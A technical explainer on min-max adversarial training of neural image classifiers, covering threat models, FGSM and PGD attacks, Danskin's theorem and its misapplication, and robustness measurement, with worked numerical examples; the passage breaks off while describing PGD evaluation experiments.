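# Min-max adversarial training of neural networks: the inner attack, its cost, and what it implies for partly informed attackers

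## What adversarial examples are and what an attacker may know

Min-max adversarial training fits a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the network's output. For each training example, the method searches for the allowed change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to lower its error on the changed example.

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the weakness it studies is older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early cases to 1988, and early cases involving spam filters to 2004, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013 two research groups independently showed how to use gradients to build such attacks on neural networks, and one of them named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

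### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, written as a list of pixel values, and returns one score for each class. It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and (in a common design) replaces a negative total with zero. The arrangement of layers and units is called the architecture. Training finds the weights, written together as θ.

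A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If a network with three classes gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

Training requires a measure of how wrong such an output is, usually the cross-entropy loss L(θ, x, y). This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the true class y of the image x. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the one with score 2, and 1.41 if it is the one with score 1. The loss approaches 0 as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

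The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. A developer who trains a network holds the images fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the sign of each entry shows whether to raise or lower that pixel's intensity. Both computations use backpropagation, so anyone who can train a network can also attack it if they have its weights.

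### An adversarial example and why small changes suffice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known one. They took a photograph of a panda and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, following the sign of the input gradient of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The change matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, after the network rescales the pixel values. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview of the technique and its use in radiology, repeats the finding that the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3%, although a person sees no difference between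 the two.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect using a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, w·x. Adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the score increases most when every entry has size ε and the sign of the matching weight. The increase is then εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same.

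A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score shifts by about 4.8, which would be more than enough to change the prediction in the three-class example above, where neighbouring scores were 1 apart. Random changes of the same size per pixel would typically shift the score by less than 0.1, because their contributions mostly cancel.

The failure does not require nonlinearity, although earlier explanations blamed the nonlinearity of real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues produced the same failure in logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Its error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

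### The allowed changes and their size

Whether an altered image counts as an adversarial example depends on how much alteration one allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which casts adversarial training as a min-max problem, specifies in advance a perturbation set S of every change δ that the attacker may add to an image. In that paper, and in much of the work on images, S consists of all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single value in the image, and ε is the attacker's budget. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. The result must also be a valid image, so attack programs clip values that leave the permitted range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

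An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often rescales these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 in either direction on the original scale, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and one of 250 can become anything from 242 to 255, the maximum.

The ℓ2 norm measures the overall size of the change as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. An ℓ2 budget permits quite different alterations. Moving all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. With the same ℓ2 budget and no ℓ∞ limit, an attacker could instead move three values from one end of the range to the other and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Some attacks set no budget and look for the smallest change that succeeds.

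Each of these norms is a proxy for human perception, since a person should still put the altered picture in its original class. How large ε can be before the proxy fails depends on the data. Handwritten digits are close to pure black and white, and people read them easily at the ε = 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, which is about eight times the budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues consider better notions of image similarity an important topic for future research.

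The attacker considered here changes an input when the network is already in use. NIST calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, or tampers with the model itself, before the network is deployed. Min-max training defends against evasion. The name "adversarial training" can be confusing because this method also trains the network on altered images, but the developer supplies them, with their correct labels.

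### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows the training data, the training settings and any defence in place. According to NIST, the main reason to assume so much knowledge is to test a system against the worst case.

A black-box attacker knows none of these things. The attacker can only send inputs to the model and see the results (query access), or attack a substitute model and try the altered inputs on the real one. The results may be class probabilities or only the predicted label. NIST reports that recent techniques can still evade a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

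Grey-box attackers fall between these two and know only part of the setup. NIST's examples include an attacker who has the weights but not the training data, and one who knows the architecture but not the weights. If a company keeps its network's weights secret but uses public training data and a standard training method, an attacker can train copies of the network and use them for a transfer attack, which is an attack computed on one model and used against another. Rambau and Richter tried this on small pictures of clothing in *Towards Robust Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They trained networks from scratch on the target's training data and kept five whose class probabilities resembled the target's on a sample of images. For one picture from each of ten classes, they computed a small change designed to make all five copies misclassify it. Two of the ten altered pictures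 fooled the target, compared with one in ten when they computed the changes on a single copy.

Rambau and Richter rightly call the experiment preliminary. It used ten pictures and one tiny target network, so the difference between one hit and two may be luck. Their measurements of the copies are more informative, and show that knowing how a network was trained is far from knowing its weights. Networks trained from scratch on the same data behaved much like the target, but the absolute differences between their weights and the target's added up to roughly 890 to 970. By comparison, briefly retraining a network on one additional image changed its weights by less than 0.1.

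An attacker may also know the model but not the defence around it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, built a defence for this situation. They gave the classifier an auxiliary output and trained it so that on a clean image the main and auxiliary outputs form a pair of classes listed in a table. The system rejects an image as adversarial if its pair is not in the table. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the auxiliary output will look for a change that alters only the main output, and the system detects the attack from the mismatch between the two outputs.

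Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how much this attacker knows. In their threat model, the attacker knows the defence method but not its parameters, whereas a later passage describes an attacker who is unaware that a defence exists. The difference matters because an attacker who knows about the auxiliary output can search for a change that moves both outputs to a matching pair. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a connection between the two outputs to make that search harder.

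| Attacker | Weights | Architecture | Training data | Defence | Query access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box: trains copies (Rambau and Richter) | No | Yes | Yes | None in place | Yes, used to select copies |
| Grey-box: has the model, not the defence (Wang and colleagues) | The classifier's only | Yes | Not specified | The method at most | Can run the classifier directly |
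| Black-box | No | No | No | No | At most |

Other authors define grey-box attacks differently. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, apply the term to attacks from a model with the target's architecture and training procedure but different weights, and they take such models from intermediate stages of the target's own training. They also include partly trained models with a different architecture, which others would call black-box. Mądry and colleagues describe an attack from an independently trained copy of the target as black-box, although training such a copy requires knowing the architecture and the training data. Wang and colleagues even give their black-box attacker the target's training set. A reported figure for "black-box" robustness therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker had.

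### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images, held out of training, that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues report both for a network trained by the min-max method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 pixel levels out of 255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under white-box FGSM. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several smaller steps, it was 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. When the 7-step attack used an independently trained copy of the network instead, robust accuracy was 64.2%.

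The network and the budget were the same each time, and only the attack differed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain under the worst allowed change to every image, and the true figure may be much lower. Mądry and colleagues point to a case where it must have been lower. In 2015, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, after testing only against FGSM. But any budget above 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

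## The min-max objective and the weight update it calls for

Measured robust accuracy depends on which attack a researcher runs, so it is an awkward target for training. Min-max training tries to minimize the highest loss that any allowed change to the input could cause, whether or not a particular attack finds that change. We assume for now that the developer can always find the worst change. Real attacks only approximate it, but the assumption makes it easier to see what the objective guarantees and how the weights should move.

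### The objective

Mądry and colleagues write the training problem as

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the cross-entropy loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image x + δ. The label y stays the same because a slightly altered image of a panda still shows a panda. The maximum over S is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on that image, and the search for it is the inner maximisation. E averages this maximum over the images, with their labels, that the network will process in use. The result, ρ(θ), is a single number for each choice of weights, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that make it small. If S contains only the zero change, the problem reduces to ordinary training.

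In the min-max objective, the developer chooses the weights θ first and the attacker then responds to those exact weights, so the objective assumes a white-box attacker. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can also choose a different change for each image.

Developers cannot average the worst-case loss over all future images, so they average it over N training images. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the inner problem then splits into N separate searches, because changing one image does not affect the loss on another. If the worst losses on two images are 0.3 and 0.9, the objective is their average, 0.6.

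A low value on the training images does not guarantee a low value on future ones. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, studied how the two are related in an idealised problem where the developer may choose any classifier, including ones that no given network could represent, and the loss is one minus the probability of the true class. They proved that as the sample grows, its best classifiers and attacks approach those for the whole population, and they derived bounds on the remaining gap. They idealised the problem because real networks are too complicated to analyse in this way, so the theorems do not establish how many images a particular network needs.

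### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace the form of their objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote between 1939 and 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. A statistician using such a rule does not know which distribution produced the data and guards against the least favourable one. Robust optimisation later applied the same principle to planning and design problems with uncertain inputs. For example, an engineer who knows only the range of a load can choose the design that performs best under the worst load in that range.

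Huang, Xu, Schuurmans and Szepesvári brought this approach to adversarial examples in 2015 with *Learning with a Strong Adversary*. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban did the same that year, in the paper that tested its networks only against FGSM. According to Mądry and colleagues, both groups posed a version of the min-max problem, but considered the inner maximisation hard and replaced the loss with a linear approximation. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step maximises that approximation. The common practice of training on FGSM examples is therefore a rough way of solving the same problem.

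The min-max formula was already known in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues claimed that developers could solve it well enough to be useful. They replaced the single-step attack with a multi-step one, offered evidence that it comes close to the best attack gradients can find, and gave a theoretical argument for the weight update. They also used the objective to specify, before choosing an attack or a defence, what a robust network must withstand.

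### Linear classifiers, where the worst change is known exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and suppose the classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. The margin y(w·x) is then positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy and falls as the margin rises, so the attacker maximises the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

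Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the worst change moves every input by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for a weighted sum. This reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. For ε = 0.2, the worst change is (−0.2, +0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.7). Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the margin drops by 0.6 to 0.9, and the loss rises to 0.34. The attacker would need ε = 0.5 to bring the margin to zero.

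Min-max training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* uses this convexity in its solvers for large regression and classification problems. These solvers converge much faster than the methods used for deep networks.

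The subtraction's effect on the final classifier depends on the norm. Suppose a linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling its weights leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction matters. In ordinary training, the weights slowly turn towards the max-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point.

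Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, analysed an ℓ2 budget, with which the attacker cuts the margin by ε times the length of w. If all examples have the same budget, every point moves the same distance towards the boundary, whatever the boundary's direction. Min-max training then finds the same classifier as ordinary training, provided the budget is smaller than the distance from the best boundary to the nearest point. It finds a different classifier when some examples have larger budgets, because the boundary has to stay further away from those examples.

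An ℓ∞ budget changes the direction of the learned classifier, because how much the attacker can cut the margin depends on how the classifier spreads its weight across features. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.41, so the attacker gains more against the second. A dataset in Feng and Paudice's *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) illustrates this. It has two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both in class +1, and the attacker has a budget of ¼. Ordinary training tends toward the direction (0.89, 0.45). Min-max training tends toward (1, 0), which ignores the second feature, because the attacker can reduce that feature to zero on the first point, and weight on it then doesn't help there.

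Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent finds this robust direction at any constant step size, as long as some linear classifier withstands every allowed change to the training data. A 2020 proof by Li and colleagues covered only step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of inputs, which nobody uses in training. Convergence is very slow. On the two-point dataset, the distance to the robust direction after t steps behaves like (ln ln t)/(ln t), which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. The direction that ordinary training converges to is 0.46 away from the robust one.

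In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large step size makes the loss fluctuate at first, but the loss then falls steadily and faster than with small steps. Feng and Paudice's other main result is that min-max training may never reach this steady phase. For any number of steps T above a modest threshold, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the constant step size. If training continues, the loss on this dataset rises infinitely often. The dataset is a single example with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than ε. The best weight for each small feature is zero, but the attacker reverses its perturbation of the feature as soon as the weight crosses zero, so the weights keep overshooting.

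The construction is extreme, since it needs about 16T⁴ features, or 1.6 billion for T = 100. On any fixed dataset that meets the required condition, the loss still falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. But the mechanism does not depend on the size of the example. Min-max training pushes weights towards values where the attacker's best response switches, which is also where a gradient step is least reliable.

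### What a small value guarantees

The objective is attractive mainly because a low value rules out successful attacks of every kind within the budget. If a classifier picks a wrong class, that class is at least as probable as the true class. The true class then has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

Now let r be the share of images on which some allowed change causes an error. Each of these images has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, and no image has a loss below zero. The average ρ(θ) is therefore at least r ln 2, which gives

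robust error r ≤ ρ(θ) / ln 2.

An objective of 0.07 limits the robust error to about 10%, and an objective of 0.35 limits it to about 50%. Above 0.69 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The same argument applies to a single image. The worst-case loss in the linear example was 0.34, which is below 0.69, so no change within the budget can make the classifier get that image wrong.

The limit can be very loose. If the worst-case loss is 14 on 5% of images and close to zero on the rest, the average is 0.7 and the limit guarantees nothing, although the robust error may be only 5%. A correct classification can also have a high loss. A ten-class network that gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and every other class less is right, but its loss is 1.61. For the same reason, the change that raises cross-entropy most is not always the one that causes an error.

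The inequality also gives a lower bound on the objective, which gives a sense of how far real networks are from a useful guarantee. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so its robust error is at least 54.2% and its objective on those test images is at least 0.38. Their MNIST network, trained on handwritten digits, classified 89.3% of images correctly under their strongest attack at ε = 0.3, so its objective is at least 0.07. It could be higher, depending on changes to the images that the attack didn't find.

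This last point limits the guarantee most in practice. The inequality requires the true maximum loss for each image, averaged over the images the network will process. A developer who uses the loss found by an attack instead may underestimate this average, so the limit calculated from it may be false.

### Danskin's theorem and the update

To lower ρ(θ) by gradient descent, the developer needs the gradient of a maximum. This looks difficult because changing the weights changes the loss on the current worst input and may also change which input is worst. A theorem Danskin published in 1967 addresses this difficulty.

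For one image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. The theorem requires that S be compact, which an ℓ∞ budget satisfies, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exist and vary continuously with both θ and δ. Under these conditions, if the weights move in a direction h, the worst-case loss φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h·∇g(θ, δ*) among all the worst changes δ*,

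where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one worst change, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇g(θ, δ*). The attacker can still adapt after the weights move, but for a very small move the benefit of adapting is negligible compared with the effect of the move itself.

To update the weights, the developer finds the worst change δ* for each image in a batch, holds it fixed, and computes the weight gradient on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example. The developer averages these gradients over the batch and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The developer does not need to differentiate through the search for δ*.

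The linear example confirms this, because its worst-case loss has an explicit formula. The gradient of that loss with respect to w is −0.29 × (0.8, 0.7), which equals the ordinary logistic gradient at the altered input (0.8, 0.7). A step of size 1 in the opposite direction changes w from (2, −1) to about (2.23, −0.80) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.34 to 0.26, even after the attacker responds to the new weights.

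Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, most contain ReLUs, units that replace negative totals with zero and have no well-defined slope at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on such a point. Second, gradient attacks find damaging changes but can't guarantee that they are the worst. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply in that case, and relies on the method's good results in practice. Liang and colleagues warn that if the attack falls well short of the maximum, the update can point the wrong way, and add that developers usually stop the search early.

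Mądry and colleagues offer a partial answer. If an attack finds the worst change within some smaller region of S, the theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that region, so the update makes progress against that attacker. This claim is much weaker than the original, because the loss may rise for changes outside the region. They also report that the loss on adversarial training examples fell consistently during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training attack produced those examples, so the curves show that the networks became more resistant to that attack, but not whether the true maximum loss fell.

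Feng and Paudice studied the outer problem in networks by measuring sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. They tracked it throughout training for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using full gradient descent. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that value. In min-max training, it rose at first and then fluctuated with a downward trend. Random changes to the images did not have this effect, so the cause seems to be the attacker's choice of changes rather than the fact that the inputs change. Nobody has a general explanation yet.

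### When several changes tie for worst

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem than it supports. In an appendix corollary, they claim that moving the weights against the loss gradient at any worst-case input change lowers the worst-case loss, even when several changes are equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss at every learning rate.

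The proof has a sign error. Let h be the weight gradient at the chosen worst change. The proof applies the theorem to the direction +h and correctly finds that the worst-case loss rises at a rate of at least ‖h‖², but training moves along −h. If the worst-case loss had an ordinary gradient, a rise along +h would imply a fall along −h. But when several changes tie for the worst, it has no ordinary gradient and can rise in both directions.

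Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to an image tie for the highest loss. The weight gradient of the loss is (1, 2) at change A and (1, −2) at change B. If the attack returns A, the developer moves the weights along −(1, 2). The loss at A then changes at the rate −1 − 4 = −5, and the loss at B at the rate −1 + 4 = +3. The attacker can switch to B, so the worst-case loss rises at rate 3. Moving along (−1, 0) instead would have lowered both losses at rate 1.

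Exact ties may be rare in a network with millions of weights, but near-ties cause the same trouble for steps of ordinary size. Let the loss be 1.00 at A and 0.99 at B, with the same gradients. There is now a single worst change, so by the theorem a small enough step along −(1, 2) lowers the worst-case loss. But the step size must be below about 0.003, because beyond that the loss at B rises above 1.00. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima with similar losses around the same image, so near-ties are probably common.

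Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several adversarial examples at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the algorithm as computing the weight gradient at each example and looking for the weighted average of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example above, equal weights on the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) give (1, 0), and moving against it lowers both losses. In principle the average should cover every worst change, but there may be infinitely many, so a finite collection is an approximation. The developer must also find several adversarial examples for every update.

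On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi training was more stable than PGD training and raised robustness faster in the early stages. The networks used smooth units in place of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are closer to what most developers use, PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

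The flawed update may work partly because training does not need every step to be an improvement. If both losses in the two-weight example start at 1.0, a step of size 0.1 along −(1, 2) changes them to 0.5 at A and 1.3 at B. The attack now returns B, and a step of the same size along −(1, −2) brings both losses to 0.8. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have ended in the same place without first raising the loss at B to 1.3. The errors cancel here because the attack finds the new worst change each time. This may be why the mistake in the corollary did so little harm in practice, but it gives no reason for ordinary training to beat DDi on standard networks.

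### Small steps and full retraining

The cancellation also depends on moving the weights only a little between attacks. A developer could instead retrain the model completely on the current adversarial examples, compute new ones against the retrained model, and repeat. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat this as a game in which each side in turn responds as well as it can to the other's last move, and prove that play may never converge, even for a linear classifier and a simple model of data that contains both robust and non-robust features.

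Alternating between attacking a classifier and retraining it can cycle forever. Suppose one feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and a second feature is 0.1 times the label. The attacker may change each by 0.2. If the classifier has a positive weight on the second feature, the attacker shifts that feature to −0.1 times the label. A classifier retrained on this data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature the other way, to 0.3 times the label, and the next classifier returns to a positive weight.

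The solution is to give the second feature no weight. If the attacker shifts it to exactly zero, it carries no information about the label, and retraining leaves its weight at zero. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Balcan and colleagues proved that their game has exactly one such equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and that its classifier is robust. In the small example, the attacker reaches the equilibrium with a change of 0.1, half the budget. Retraining against an attacker who always makes the largest harmful change will therefore never lead the developer to the equilibrium.

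Charles, Rajput, Wright and Papailiopoulos (2019) compared full retraining after each attack with taking a gradient step, using data that a linear classifier can separate. The number of rounds needed to reach a large margin can grow exponentially with full retraining, but grows only polynomially with gradient steps. Gradient descent without adversarial examples may also need exponentially many steps, so fast progress on such data requires both the adversarial examples and the small steps.

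## Finding the worst perturbation with gradient steps

The weight update requires the worst allowed change to each training image. A formula gives that change for a linear classifier, but no practical formula exists for a neural network, so the developer has to search for the change. Nearly all practical searches follow the input gradient.

### FGSM, a single step

For small changes δ, the loss is roughly linear:

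L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the input gradient at the original image x. The attacker can't influence L(θ, x, y), and so tries to make g·δ as large as possible. This is a weighted sum of the pixel changes, with the gradient entries as weights, so the attacker can treat it like the score of a linear classifier. Each pixel value has its own limit under an ℓ∞ budget, and the best change moves every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry:

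δ = ε sign(g),

which is the FGSM step. The linear approximation predicts that this step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁.

The size of a gradient entry affects the predicted rise in loss but not the size of the FGSM step. For g = (2, −0.01) and ε = 0.1, FGSM moves both pixels by 0.1, although the second adds only 0.001 to a predicted rise of 0.201. Each pixel has its own limit, so moving the second doesn't restrict the first. Under an ℓ2 budget, all pixels share one limit, so moving the second leaves less room to move the first, which raises the loss more. The best change is then ε times g divided by its length, or about (0.1, −0.0005).

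In a network, the linear approximation of the loss is reliable only near x, yet FGSM changes every pixel as much as the budget allows. FGSM is still often enough to break an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier without adversarial examples, and its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. But min-max training needs the most damaging change, and at large budgets FGSM can find a much less damaging one. At small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and multi-step attacks find similar examples.

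### PGD, many small steps

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it relies on the linear approximation only over a short distance. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) For an ℓ∞ budget and one image, it works as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
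2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project δ back onto S by replacing entries above ε with ε and entries below −ε with −ε. Then clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a chosen number of steps, and return either the last δ or the one with the highest loss.

Suppose ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a red value of 250 starts at 253 after the random draw. If its gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 255 and the second to 257. That is within the budget, but pixel values can't exceed 255, so the clip returns it to 255.

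The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes FGSM as one step of PGD with α = ε. This holds exactly when the search starts from zero. The chapter's PGD code doesn't clip to the pixel range, so it can push a black pixel below the minimum valid value, which makes its attacker a little stronger than any real one.

Clipping is an exact projection for an ℓ∞ budget because each pixel value has its own interval. For an ℓ2 budget, Liang and colleagues note that projecting first onto the pixel range and then onto the ℓ2 ball produces an allowed image, though it may not be the nearest one. For most other measures of distance, the projection has no formula, and existing versions of PGD do not apply.

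### How the settings matter

A loss with a single input shows what can go wrong. Let the loss be sin(3δ) for δ between −1 and 1, and start at δ = 0. The slope there is 3, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.14. It has gone past the peak and down the other side. PGD with α = 0.25 does better:

| Steps taken | δ | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.682 | 2.20 |
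| 2 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.778 | −1.88 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.21 |

The maximum loss is 1, at δ ≈ 0.52. PGD reaches δ = 0.50, where the loss is 0.997, after two steps. It then alternates between δ = 0.50 and δ = 0.75, because a signed step has the same length however small the slope is. If the attack stops after five steps, returning the last δ gives a loss of 0.778, while returning the best δ gives 0.997. The tutorial's code returns the last δ. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), return the one with the highest loss, which adds almost no computation because the attack already passes through every candidate.

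A smaller α reduces the overshoot but needs more steps. With α = 0.05, four steps reach only δ = 0.2 and a loss of 0.56. The product of α and the number of steps limits how far δ can move. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. Those steps can move a pixel value by up to 0.4, enough to get from the centre of its interval to either end but not from one end to the other. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 at ε = 8, so a pixel value could move by up to 14 in an interval 16 wide.

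The starting point can matter more than either setting. In the example, the slope is negative everywhere below δ = −0.52. A search that starts in that region moves left to δ = −1, where the loss is −0.14, and stays because the projection undoes every further step. About 24% of random starts end this way, however many steps the search takes. Restarting from new random points makes failure much less likely, and the chance that five independent starts all fail is below 0.1%.

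Mądry and colleagues varied both the steps and the restarts against their MNIST network:

| Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Fifty times as much computing lowered the measured accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. That difference matters in a test of robustness, but it would not justify the extra computing in training, where the developer has to attack every image on each pass through the data. Mądry and colleagues use a single start per image during training, since each image gets a new random start on the next pass.

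The random start also has a purpose specific to training. According to the tutorial, if the attack always begins at the original image, the network can learn a loss surface with a small gradient there, even though the loss rises steeply nearby. The attack then makes little progress and stops producing useful training examples.

More steps in the training attack improve robust accuracy only up to a point. Mianjy and Arora trained networks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and tested each with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy was 20.1% after training with 2 steps, 34.2% with 4, and 48.9% with both 16 and 32. Clean accuracy fell from 90.5% with 2 steps to 77.9% with 32.

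The number of steps needed also differs between images. Liang and colleagues studied Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and adds momentum. APGD is part of AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks for testing robustness. They ran APGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the step at which it found its highest loss. For most images, this step came after AutoAttack's default limit, so the default settings can stop before APGD finds its best perturbation. For some images, even 500 steps may have been too few.

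### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

If the attacker knew which ReLUs would output zero and which would pass their totals on unchanged, the network would reduce to a linear function of the pixels. A linear program could then find the allowed change that raises a given wrong class's score furthest above the true class's. But changes within the budget can switch the state of many ReLUs, and k such ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of states. If k is 50, the attacker might have to solve about 10^15 linear programs for every wrong class.

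Cleverer algorithms rule out many combinations without checking them, but the problem remains hard in general. Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex solver for ReLU networks, proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes such a network's output meet a given condition. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size. Particular networks may still be easy, because the result concerns the hardest cases. Liang and colleagues note that for small networks, mixed-integer programming can find the exact smallest change that causes an error.

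Training with exact solutions would mean solving an integer program for every image on every pass. The tutorial rules this out because each program would have about one variable per hidden unit, and even its digit classifier, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47,000 hidden units. Developers can instead compute a certified bound on the maximum, which takes less computation but is usually too high.

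### How close PGD comes

Since nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, Mądry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that PGD comes close to it. They took five images from each of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

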